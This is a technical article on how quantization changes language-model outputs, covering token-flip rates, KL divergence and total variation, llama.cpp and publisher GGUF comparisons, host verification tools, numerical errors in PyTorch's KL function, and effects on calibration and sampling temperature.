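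The range for total variation was so wide that passing it proves little. The measured ratios are better evidence, because all eight were between 0.98 and 1.05. The 5.5% test was so strict that only 38% of the pairs in the main study would have passed. Even so, KL divergence did worse on code, where copies made in different ways deviated from a shared curve by a median of 7.5%, compared with 2.4% on the earlier texts. The largest typical deviation was for SparseGPT with half the weights removed, which flipped 21% more tokens than the curve predicted. This pruning spread its damage more evenly across tokens, so KL divergence understated the number of flips. With total variation instead of KL divergence, the median deviation was 2.7%, though Felicio had not planned that comparison.

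A further registered test used three models from outside the study, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Granite-3.3-8B. It included copies running on software that people use in practice, because the main study had only simulated compression. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of these 38 copies, but the median ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used measurements on one text to predict flips on another. Predictions from total variation had median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, and Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%. Predictions from KL divergence had errors of 34% to 53%.

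The 8-bit floating-point format remains untested because 10 of the 12 runs produced invalid numbers. This gap matters because the format was one of the three in Kurtić and colleagues' audit. Felicio also tried two mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the weights are active for each token. The main patterns held, but neither model had more than about 30 billion weights. Fine-tuned, distilled and image-reading models also remain untested. Such changes may not disturb the logits as randomly as rounding does, so the ratio may not stay near one for these models.

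### How flips build up in a whole answer

In normal use, without teacher forcing, one flip can change everything after it. If each token flipped independently with a probability of 2%, close to the 1.9% measured for the Qwen copy, the chance that a copy would match the original for $n$ tokens would be $0.98^n$:

| Length | Chance of an identical text |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 82% |
| 50 tokens | 36% |
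| 100 tokens | 13% |
| 500 tokens | 0.004% |

Flips cluster where the model has several close decisions near one another, and some answers contain more close decisions than others. Suppose half of all answers had no flips and the other half had a flip rate of 4% per token. The overall rate would still be 2%, but 51% of the 100-token answers would match. The 13% estimate, which assumes that flips are independent, is therefore probably too low.

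Speculative decoding gives direct evidence that flips cluster. Felicio studied 43 pairs, each made up of a draft model and the model that checks its tokens, and used the flip rate to calculate how many drafted tokens the checking model would accept if flips were independent. The result was too high for every pair, by a little over 2 points on average. Using the actual sequence of agreements and flips largely removed the error, though the simpler calculation still worked for ranking drafts. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, predictions from total variation were off by 1.1% to 2.4% on average. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code.

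According to *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, the KL divergence between two models' probabilities for a whole text is exactly the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over texts that the original model would write. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token text has a KL divergence of 2. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation of up to 1, the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing about the finished text.

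Counting how many tokens two texts share before they first differ avoids these calculations. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) let the original model continue a prompt, always taking its most probable token. They then feed this continuation to the compressed copy and find the first position where the copy would have chosen a different token. Both models have seen the same text up to that point, so a single pass shows exactly where the copy's own answer would have departed from the original's.

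They also prove that perplexity can't guarantee that the copy makes the same decisions as the original. If a model's two leading tokens are almost tied at every position, a tiny increase for the second token flips every decision but barely changes any probability, so perplexity stays almost the same. The proof only shows that this is possible, since real models have large gaps between the top two tokens at most positions. Perplexity is more informative when the copy is scored on the original's continuation. Any token with more than half the probability ranks first, so the copy must give the original's token a probability of at most one half wherever a decision flips. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of this perplexity. A perplexity of 1.02 allows flips on at most 2.9% of tokens.

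Deiseroth and colleagues then compressed Llama-2-7B in several ways. In some versions they compressed only a selection of its weight matrices, choosing those that did least damage either to perplexity or to the position of the first difference:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity | Average benchmark score | Average tokens before the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.472 | 50.79 | |
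| 8-bit, all matrices | 5.505 | 50.81 | 36 |
| 8-bit, 150 matrices chosen by perplexity | 5.500 | 50.72 | 46 |
| 8-bit, 150 matrices chosen by first difference | 5.489 | 50.75 | 72 |
| 4-bit, all matrices | 5.665 | 48.34 | 11 |
| 4-bit, 16 matrices chosen by perplexity | 5.511 | 49.91 | 45 |
| 4-bit, 16 matrices chosen by first difference | 5.475 | 50.13 | 205 |

The fully 8-bit copy scored slightly higher than the original on the benchmarks, but its text diverged from the original's after an average of 36 tokens. Choosing matrices by where the texts first differed made them match for longer, as expected when the same measure is used to choose and to judge. It improved the benchmark averages by only 0.03 and 0.22 points, so a longer match is weak evidence of better answers.

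In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the unchanged model's text also differed between runs after 102 tokens. A first difference at token 36 is clearly earlier than the ordinary variation in that one test, but a first difference at token 205 might be ordinary variation.

The first difference between the two models' outputs can be harmless or serious. In one example, the prompt described St. Joseph's Church in Galveston, Texas, and ended at the start of a sentence about the building. The original model wrote that the church was in the Gothic Revival style, which agrees with the Wikipedia article. The 8-bit copy chose a different first word and wrote that the church had stood on another street until 1892, a claim missing from the article's continuation.

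## KL divergence and top-token agreement in open-weight practice

Most people who run an open-weight model on their own computer download a copy that someone else has compressed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the community has published hundreds of GGUF files of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone. Running a full set of benchmarks on each would take too much compute, so publishers post measurements that need less, usually perplexity and KL divergence, even though neither is good at ranking copies that are close to the original.

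Users have pushed publishers towards KL divergence. In the Hugging Face post *KL Divergence as Performance Metric*, a user asked a publisher to report it instead of perplexity, which can fall by chance even when compression has made the model worse. Some publishers still advertise perplexity, as in the claim of "best in class perplexity for the given memory footprint" on the model card *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*.

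### The llama.cpp procedure

The measurement uses llama.cpp's perplexity program, which saves the 16-bit model's logits for a text and then compares the compressed copy's logits with them. It calculates the KL divergence from the original to the copy at each position. It prints the mean divergence with a margin of error, several percentiles, and top-token agreement.

The documentation for llama.cpp has results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on WikiText-2. The 8-bit copy has a mean KL divergence of 0.0014 from the original and ranks the same token first at 97.7% of positions. For the popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, the figures are 0.031 and 91.9%. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the same format gives 0.013 and 94.7%, so the format alone doesn't determine how much a copy's predictions differ from the original's.

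The program also prints how much the probability of the correct next token has changed. According to the documentation, gains and losses of similar size mean that rounding has only added noise, while losses much larger than the gains mean that the model has become worse. In the 8-bit Llama 3, the worst 1% of tokens lost at least 3.7 percentage points of probability and the best 1% gained at least 3.5, which looks like noise. In the 4-bit copy, these thresholds were 19.6 and 12.1 points, and for the worst and best 0.1% of tokens they were 56.1 and 27.1.

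Very small values from this tool are unreliable. The program saves space by storing the original model's logits as 16-bit integers, and this alone gave the 16-bit Llama 3 a KL divergence of 0.00055 from itself, about 40% of the 8-bit copy's figure. Another comparison in the documentation, between two 16-bit formats, gave only 0.000025, so the size of this error depends on the hardware or the version. The saved file can also be wrong. JohannesGaessler, who shares such files so that others can skip the first run, deleted the one for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 Instruct because unstable hardware might have corrupted it.

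### One published table, line by line

In *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026), Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, compared its own files with those of other publishers. The table below shows nine of the 29 rows, from the largest file to the smallest. The digit in each format's name is roughly its number of bits per weight. The last column is the 99.9th percentile of KL divergence, the value that one position in a thousand exceeds.

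| Publisher and format | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth, Q8_K_XL | 36.04 | 6.535 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| AesSedai, Q5_K_M | 24.45 | 6.536 | 0.0058 | 0.21 |
| AesSedai, Q4_K_M | 20.62 | 6.567 | 0.0096 | 0.32 |
| bartowski, Q4_K_M | 19.77 | 6.610 | 0.0182 | 0.58 |
| Unsloth, Q4_K_XL | 19.17 | 6.592 | 0.0137 | 0.41 |
| Unsloth, MXFP4_MOE | 18.17 | 6.600 | 0.0272 | 0.78 |
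| bartowski, Q3_K_M | 14.95 | 6.772 | 0.0585 | 1.78 |
| Unsloth, Q2_K_XL | 12.04 | 7.044 | 0.0970 | 2.91 |
| bartowski, IQ2_XXS | 8.15 | 9.343 | 0.3457 | 6.06 |

The 8-bit file in the first row is the closest to the original. The 5-bit file below it has practically the same perplexity but more than twice the KL divergence, both on average and in the tail. Someone comparing only perplexity would see almost no difference between the two files.

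The next three rows are 4-bit files within 1.5 GB of one another. AesSedai's is the largest and the closest to the original. Bartowski's Q4_K_M is slightly larger than Unsloth's Q4_K_XL but farther from the original, with a mean KL divergence of 0.0182 against 0.0137. Unsloth ran the comparison and has an interest in the result, but the tool is public, so anyone with the files can repeat the test.

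The MXFP4 file, which uses a 4-bit floating-point format, has a lower perplexity than bartowski's Q4_K_M (6.600 against 6.610) but a mean KL divergence 1.5 times as high. MXFP4 also performed poorly in Unsloth's separate tests of individual weight tables, and Unsloth has stopped using the format in its mixed-precision files.

In the 3-bit and 2-bit rows, the clearest warning is in the tail of the KL divergence. If the original was almost certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 2.91 at that position means the copy gave the token a probability of $e^{-2.91}$, or about 5%. The 2-bit file from Unsloth has a KL divergence at least this high at one position in a thousand, although its perplexity is only 8% above the 8-bit file's. In the last row, perplexity has risen by 43%, and any of the three measures would justify rejecting the file.

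The table leaves out the test text, the context length, the precision of the reference and the model's name. The file sizes fit Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and Unsloth mentions elsewhere that most people test GGUF files on Wikipedia text in windows of 512 tokens. The table also went out of date quickly, because Unsloth replaced its files on 5 March 2026 and the Q4_K_XL file grew from 19.2 to 20.7 GB.

### Choosing which layers keep more bits

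Publishers also use KL divergence when making a compressed file, because rounding some kinds of weight table does far more harm than rounding others. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Unsloth tried 121 configurations, varying the number of bits for each kind of table, and compared each one's 99.9th percentile of KL divergence with the disk space it saved.

Two of the three large feed-forward tables tolerated 3 bits well, and the third was slightly more sensitive. The attention tables were much more sensitive. Rounding one small output table to 2 bits greatly increased KL divergence and saved almost no space. The obvious approach is to round the large, tolerant tables to low precision and keep the rest at higher precision. *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF* (2026) on Hugging Face describes another version made in much the same way.

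Other publishers have used Unsloth's results to make their own files. According to the card *Qwen3.5 9B unsloth mlx*, its publisher based the whole recipe on Unsloth's measurements of the Qwen3.5 architecture, although the configurations Unsloth released are for the 35-billion-weight model. Any bias in the text Unsloth measured on would carry over to files whose publishers never ran the test themselves.

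The statistic a publisher tries to improve also affects the resulting file. In the March update, Unsloth aimed to reduce the maximum KL divergence, which fell from 5.89 to 2.88 for the Q4_K_XL file. The file also grew by 1.5 GB, which may account for some of the drop. A maximum depends on a single token, so it is the least stable statistic a publisher could target.

### When the test text resembles the tuning text

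Before quantizing a model, most publishers run it on some tuning text to build an importance matrix, a record of which weights affect the output most. The quantizer then keeps the errors on those weights small. If the tuning text and the test text both come from Wikipedia, the quantized copy performs best on the kind of text the test uses. Unsloth reports that this overlap lowers both perplexity and KL divergence.

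According to the llama.cpp documentation, a 2-bit copy of Llama 3 made without an importance matrix had a KL divergence of 0.445 on WikiText. With a matrix built from only 1,000 tokens of WikiText, the divergence was 0.337, and with ten million tokens it was 0.332. Since a thousand tokens gave nearly all the improvement, the matrix probably reflects general features of the model more than features of Wikipedia, but only a test on other text, such as code or chat, could confirm that.

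Unsloth tunes on long chats and tool calls instead, and says this is why its files sometimes have higher perplexity on Wikipedia. The explanation is plausible, but it also gives Unsloth an excuse for a bad score. As evidence, Unsloth cites tests by Benjamin Marie in which its 2-bit copy of MiniMax-M2.5 beat a larger 3-bit copy from AesSedai on programming and knowledge questions despite worse perplexity and KL divergence. Unsloth lists perplexities of 0.3552 and 0.2441 and KL divergences of 9.03 and 8.28, but the labels must be swapped, because perplexity can't be below 1.

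Unsloth (2026), in its notes on a newer method called Dynamic 3.0, describes a test on 300 prompts, mostly from programming and mathematics benchmarks, that it kept out of the tuning text. The original and the copy each write 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and Unsloth compares the results. Small copies with about 77% top-token agreement matched the original on only about 8% of the prompts, if a match means that all 32 tokens agree. If flips were independent, only 0.02% of the prompts would match, so the flips must cluster heavily. Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit copies to call tools. It also says that the new method brought little improvement at the larger sizes, where it still uses the older one.

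KL divergence is usually higher on longer and more varied text. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench uses real inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens in six categories, and warns that its figures will be higher than the 0.01 to 0.03 readers may have seen for Q4_K_M files tested on Wikipedia text. Without such a warning, readers can't interpret a difference between two tables. In a table by Huy Rocks (2026), an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B has a mean KL divergence of 0.0155, six times the figure for the 8-bit file in Unsloth's table. The cause could be the model, the text or the reference.

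### What hosting companies and developers check

Companies that host open models for customers also compress them, and customers can't inspect the compressed files. The fullest public description of a host's own testing is Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* (2024), which is also marketing for its service. Fireworks has the 16-bit model answer a varied set of prompts, then scores the compressed model on the same answers by teacher forcing. It compares the 16 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and reports KL divergence and the token flip rate, which it calls the "rejection rate".

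It measures the prompt and the answer separately, because a server can compress different parts of the work in each. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Fireworks compressed more parts at each step:

| Parts compressed | MMLU | KL divergence, prompt | KL divergence, answer | Rejection rate, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit, run again) | 67.6% | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.02% |
| Most feed-forward layers | 67.5% | 0.0026 | 0.0029 | 1.7% |
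| Also the remaining layers and the attention weights | 67.7% | 0.0057 | 0.0054 | 2.4% |
| Also the KV cache | 66.5% | 0.0060 | 0.0077 | 2.9% |
| Also the attention calculations for the prompt | 66.1% | 0.0122 | 0.0080 | 2.9% |

Compressing the KV cache raised KL divergence on answers by about 40% and hardly affected prompts, while compressing attention over the prompt raised it on prompts and hardly affected answers. MMLU scores don't distinguish these effects, and they rose slightly at a step where KL divergence doubled. The figures fit Felicio's square-root law. From the mildest setting to the heaviest, the divergence on answers grew by a factor of 2.8 and the rejection rate by a factor of 1.7, which is about the square root of 2.8.

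Fireworks considers a KL divergence below 0.007 good enough for a high-quality service, though it says a single limit is hard to define. The two heaviest settings exceed 0.007 on answers. Fireworks doesn't state in its August 2024 post which setting its public service used.

Fireworks lets customers see token probabilities and urges other hosts to do the same. When a host doesn't reveal them, outsiders can't calculate KL divergence and have to test behaviour instead, as Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, does. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot reports a stark difference between its own service and another company's on a public benchmark. It found such differences to be widespread when it tested more hosts. Its Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that a host respects settings such as the sampling temperature, then runs six benchmarks chosen to expose faults in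 the serving software.

An earlier tool, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, tests tool calling. It sends Moonshot's prompts to the host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. On 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, all in the correct format. The shortfall on Fireworks is about ten times the difference between Moonshot's two services, so it is probably more than ordinary variation from random sampling. The test doesn't identify the cause, though, and compression isn't the only possibility. When a developer used the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, the main advice in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* was to use a newer chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input text. A bad template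 can cause errors even in an uncompressed model.

### What counts as the original

Some developers release a model only in compressed form. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, came out in MXFP4, and llama.cpp runs them in that format. The 4-bit release is then the most precise version available outside the company, so it has to serve as the reference. Converting its weights to 16-bit numbers adds no information. A KL divergence of zero from this reference means that a copy matches the release, but it doesn't measure how far the release is from the model before rounding. For a hosted model, Moonshot's method of using the developer's own service as the reference works even when the weights are released at low precision.

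Google released 4-bit versions of Gemma 3 that were trained to withstand rounding, alongside the ordinary 16-bit models. For the model with 12 billion weights, Unsloth measured 67.07% on MMLU for the 4-bit version and 67.15% for the ordinary one. The extra training also changed the weights, so the difference between their outputs reflects both the training and the rounding.

When the 16-bit original is too large for the tester's computer, an 8-bit copy can serve as the reference instead. The file described in *Qwen3.8-27B Q8_0 Reference Logits for KLD* holds the logits of an 8-bit copy, which its publisher calls "gold", on 20 passages from a tuning collection. If the rounding errors of two copies are independent, the KL divergence between them is roughly the sum of their divergences from the original. With the figures for Llama 3, an 8-bit reference would raise the measured divergence of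 a 4-bit copy by about 4% and that of a 6-bit copy by about 25%.

### Why PyTorch gets small divergences wrong

KL divergence is a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the two models get closer. In the earlier example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. If compression raises the second token's logit by 0.1, the terms are +0.0256 and −0.0244, and the KL divergence is 0.00125. If it raises the logit by only 0.01, the terms are +0.0025025 and −0.0024900, and the KL divergence is 0.0000125. A logit change ten times smaller makes each term about ten times smaller but the KL divergence about a hundred times smaller.

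Rounding error doesn't shrink with them. Between 0.5 and 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so storing a probability can change it by up to 0.00024, which changes the first term by about the same amount. That is a fifth of the true KL divergence in the first case and 20 times it in the second, where the computed result can easily be negative.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, a preprint of November 2026, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, running at 16 bits on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2. For the GPTQ copy, one of the two 8-bit copies mentioned earlier, PyTorch's standard function gave a mean that was 19.0% too low and negative values for 30.2% of the tokens. For the plainly rounded copy, the mean was 4.4% too low and 12.3% of the tokens had negative values. With one common setting for averaging, the function returned exactly zero for both copies.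 People often replace negative values with zero, but this only hides the error, and many of the positive values are wrong too.

An exact version of the function still overstated the means by 16.5% and 4.4% when the researchers gave it the same 16-bit probabilities, because those probabilities had already lost the information. The errors disappeared when they calculated KL divergence directly from the logits.

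The same fault can affect the choice of which layers keep more bits. Rounding one layer of this model to 8 bits gives a KL divergence of only 0.00004 to 0.00026, but PyTorch's function returned a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. In the worst case, which used a different 16-bit format and a different PyTorch function, four of the eight layers chosen to keep more bits were the wrong ones, and this raised the finished model's KL divergence by 9.8%. The most common configuration still chose the right layers, so the practical harm is uncertain. The llama.cpp tool doesn't use PyTorch, but its own comparison of two 16-bit formats gave slightly negative values at about a tenth of the positions.

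### What a report should state

A KL divergence should be reported with the names of the test text and the tuning text, so that readers can judge how similar they are. A result on Wikipedia should come with one on text closer to the intended use, such as code or chat. Context length also matters, because a KL divergence measured on 512-token windows may understate the divergence on long documents.

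The report should also give the direction of the divergence. Suppose the original gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the copy gives it 0.5, with one other token taking the rest in both models. The KL divergence is 0.64 from the original to the copy, which is the direction llama.cpp calculates, and 1.61 from the copy to the original. The two values are nearly the same for nearly identical models, so confusing the directions matters most for damaged copies.

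Publishers should report the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, top-token agreement, and the number of scored positions alongside mean KL divergence. The margins of error in llama.cpp's results imply about 140,000 scored positions on WikiText-2, so about 140 positions lie above the 99.9th percentile. llama.cpp scores only the second half of each window, so twenty 512-token passages give about 5,100 scored positions. Only about five of those lie above the 99.9th percentile, too few for a stable estimate.

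The report should give the reference's precision, the software that did the calculation, and the result of comparing the reference with itself. If that comparison gives 0.0005, two copies at 0.0010 and 0.0014 are too close to rank.

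## Changes in confidence that leave the answer the same

A compressed model and its original can rank the same token first but give it different probabilities. Suppose both answer B to a medical question, the original with a probability of 0.85 and the compressed model with 0.75. An accuracy test would score them the same. But hospital software that refers a question to a doctor unless the probability is above 0.80 would do so only with the compressed model. Sampling from the compressed model would also give B 75% of the time instead of 85%, so software that samples until several answers match would need more samples on average.

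*Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces small models that choose among fixed options in a single step, tests this on 307,900 decisions by comparing 8-bit copies of three models with their 16-bit originals. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points. The top answer changed on about 1% of decisions, and the largest change in probability on a single decision was between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on the model. In a control with 1,200 decisions, running the largest model's 16-bit weights on different software changed 0.83% of its top answers, the same share as rounding those weights to 8 bits. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold therefore has to check it on the exact model file and software they will use.

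### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.80, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. With $n_b$ of the $n$ answers in bin $b$,

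$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Take an original model and two compressed copies that give identical answers to 100 questions. They get 54 of 60 easier questions right and 26 of 40 harder ones, but their confidence differs:

| | Confidence, easier questions | Confidence, harder questions | Accuracy | ECE | Questions answered above 0.80 | Wrong answers among them |
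|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.65 | 80% | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Copy A | 0.75 | 0.55 | 80% | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 80% | 0.11 | 100 | 20 |

Copy A's error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. At the hospital's threshold, copy A would send every question to a doctor and copy B would send none, although neither copy changed any answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the tester groups answers into confidence bins. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 80 of 100 answers right and gave every answer a confidence of 0.80 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help find the 20 mistakes.

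### What 4-bit rounding did to confidence

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compressed BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA models to 4 bits with GPTQ and tested them on six sets of common-sense questions. The compressed models assigned less probability to the right answer than the originals did. The table shows the results, in percent, on HellaSwag for the models with about seven billion weights.

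| Model | Accuracy before | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.5 | 46.2 → 45.2 | 96.3 → 96.3 |
| OPT | 50.5 | 50.4 → 49.8 | 96.5 → 96.5 |
| Mistral | 61.3 | 61.1 → 59.7 | 96.9 → 96.9 |
| LLaMA | 56.9 | 56.8 → 53.7 | 96.8 → 96.5 |

All four falls in the middle column are statistically significant, but they probably reflect additional wrong answers more than lower confidence. These models assign about 97% probability to whichever answer they choose, so their average confidence in the right answer nearly equals their accuracy, as the first two columns show. Confidence in the chosen answer hardly changed. LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose from 37.8 to about 41.9 points, as you would expect if the model stayed just as confident but got more questions wrong. Calibration error also rose in most of the other tests, though on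 BoolQ it fell by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model.

Proskurina and colleagues also sorted BLOOM's and OPT's answers by the original model's confidence and found that confidence changed most where it started low. Softmax accounts for part of this pattern. If compression shifts the gap between two options' logits by 0.2, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.55, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.992. Any disturbance of the logits would therefore mostly change the probabilities of uncertain answers. These answers also have small top margins, so they flip most easily.

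### Equal accuracy at very different distances

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked for changes in probability that accuracy misses. The group includes several of the researchers who worked with Rababah on correctness agreement. They ran five models on four benchmarks, at 16 bits and in five llama.cpp formats, and measured total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original. The latter compares each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

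$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value whichever distribution comes first. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, so one very unlikely token can't dominate it the way such a token can dominate KL divergence. The table gives the results on PIQA for two 4-bit formats of nearly the same size. Q4_0 uses 4 bits for every weight table, while Q4_K keeps more bits for the sensitive ones.

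| Model and format | Accuracy | Answer flips | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B, original | 68.9% | | | |
| Q4_K | 69.2% | 3.4% | 0.136 | 0.016 |
| Q4_0 | 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 | 0.225 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 77.3% | | | |
| Q4_K | 77.1% | 2.7% | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Q4_0 | 77.2% | 4.1% | 0.215 | 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 78.8% | | | |
| Q4_K | 77.6% | 3.3% | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
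| Q4_0 | 76.9% | 4.1% | 0.030 | 0.001 |

For Llama and the European model Teuken, accuracy is indistinguishable between the two formats, but total variation is about four times as large for Q4_0. Across models, total variation is a poor guide to accuracy loss. Mistral's Q4_0 copy lost 1.9 points at a total variation of 0.030, while Teuken's lost 0.2 points at 0.560.

One reason is that Qamar and colleagues picked each answer by the likelihood of the complete option but measured distance at one position, right after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary. Much of the shift in probability may have been between tokens that begin neither option. They prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase the total variation. So even for one-token answers, 0.56 would be an upper limit on how much the answer probabilities changed, and the true figure could be far lower.

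Their yes-or-no results show how accuracy can mislead. On BoolQ, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "true" to every question at every precision. They always scored 62.2% with no answer flips, although total variation reached 0.27 and 0.28 at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.3% at 16 bits and 62.2% at 2 bits, with flips on 72% of the questions. Its 2-bit scores match those of a model that always answers "true", so a benchmark table would show an 18-point improvement even though the model had stopped telling the questions apart. The original Llama-3.1-8B also did poorly on MMLU, scoring 32.1%, which is not far above guessing and less than half the chat version's score in Kurtić and colleagues' audit.

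Qamar and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they caution that it can't be inferred from their distances. Total variation measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.70 counts the same as a rise to 0.90.

### Spreading or noise

Rounding could pull the logits closer together, which would lower the model's confidence on every question. It could also add random errors, which would raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others. A developer could undo the first effect with one correction, but no single correction would remove the random errors.

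The case for shrinking comes from Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026). According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper about compressing a small decision model, they propose that the gap $m$ between the two leading choices changes roughly along a straight line:

$$m' \approx c\,m + b, \qquad c \text{ usually below } 1$$

They report that this fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.1$, a logit gap of 2 becomes 1.5, and in a two-way choice the confidence falls from 88% to 82%. A gap of 0.1 becomes −0.02, and the answer flips. Multiplying a positive gap by 0.8 leaves it positive, so a flip requires the offset $b$ or random error.

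The gaps did not shrink in the decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, where the fitted slope was 1.00 at 8 bits, 0.99 at 6 bits and 1.01 at 5 bits. The scatter around the line grew from 0.14 at 8 bits to 0.43 at 6 bits and 0.74 at 5 bits. The change looks like noise, with a small downward shift at 5 bits.

Two other studies fit a pure noise model, in which compression adds a random error with an average of zero to each gap. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies it to quantized reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error, the chance of a flip is

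$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 89% to 100% of the flips came from gaps smaller than $2\sigma$, although the formula predicted somewhat too many flips overall. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests two models that fill in many tokens at once. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47% of the choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other, like tosses of a fair coin.

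Compression flips about half of near-ties, which is evidence against a systematic shift towards the second choice, because such a shift would flip more than half. It is not evidence against shrinking, because multiplying a gap of almost zero by 0.8 changes almost nothing. Shrinking would show up at wide gaps, and *HiFA4* (2026) has some evidence of it there. On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag questions that the original and two compressed versions all answered correctly, plain 4-bit rounding of the attention calculations narrowed the gap between the top two logits. The balance between shrinking and noise probably depends on the model and how heavily it is compressed.

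### Correcting the spread with temperature

Software that samples tokens usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it out. If compression spreads probability out, a lower temperature might undo the effect.

In *TempQuant*, Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Their 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, had the same average entropy as the original sampled at 0.74. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's logits did not raise the effective temperature. This is the best evidence that rounding causes a systematic spread in addition to noise, though it comes from a severely compressed model. A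 4-bit MXFP4 copy showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

But lowering the temperature is the wrong correction for many tokens. Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 0.80 and token B 0.20. One compressed copy gives A a lower probability but still ranks it first, while another ranks B first. The table shows the probability each copy gives to A.

| Copy | Temperature 1 | Cooled to 0.61 | Warmed to 2 |
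|---|---|---|---|
| Still prefers A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Now prefers B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Lowering the temperature repairs the copy that still ranks A first, but makes the other copy put even more probability on the wrong token. Raising it moves the flipped copy closer to the original but can't make A the top token again. At temperature 1, the KL divergence from the original is about 0.03 for the copy that ranks A first and 0.53 for the one that ranks B first. Athmaram and colleagues found the same imbalance in real text, where flipped tokens were a small share of the total but accounted for most of the divergence.

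The method uses a few hundred unlabelled responses to search for the temperature and sampling cutoff that bring the compressed model's probabilities closest to the original's. For the 3-bit Qwen3-4B, it raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.01 because the flipped tokens outweighed the others. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 51% with the new settings, up from 34% with the settings Qwen recommends for quantized copies. The original model scored about 96%.

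The gain came mostly from fewer answers getting stuck in loops. With Qwen's settings, 67% of the answers ran to the length limit, often repeating themselves, and the fitted temperature reduced this to 47.5%. A compressed Llama model that rarely looped did not improve. Athmaram and colleagues also trained a version that picks a temperature for each token, with a penalty for placing probability where the original model places little. The penalty favours lower temperatures. At a requested temperature of 0.6, this version lowered the 3-bit copy's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 23% to 11%.

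Cooling worked better on short news summaries, where the 3-bit copy didn't loop. When each model wrote eight summaries per article at temperature 0.6, 75% of the original's summaries were unique, compared with 92% of the copy's. Cooling the copy lowered its share to 76%, and warming it raised the share to 100%.

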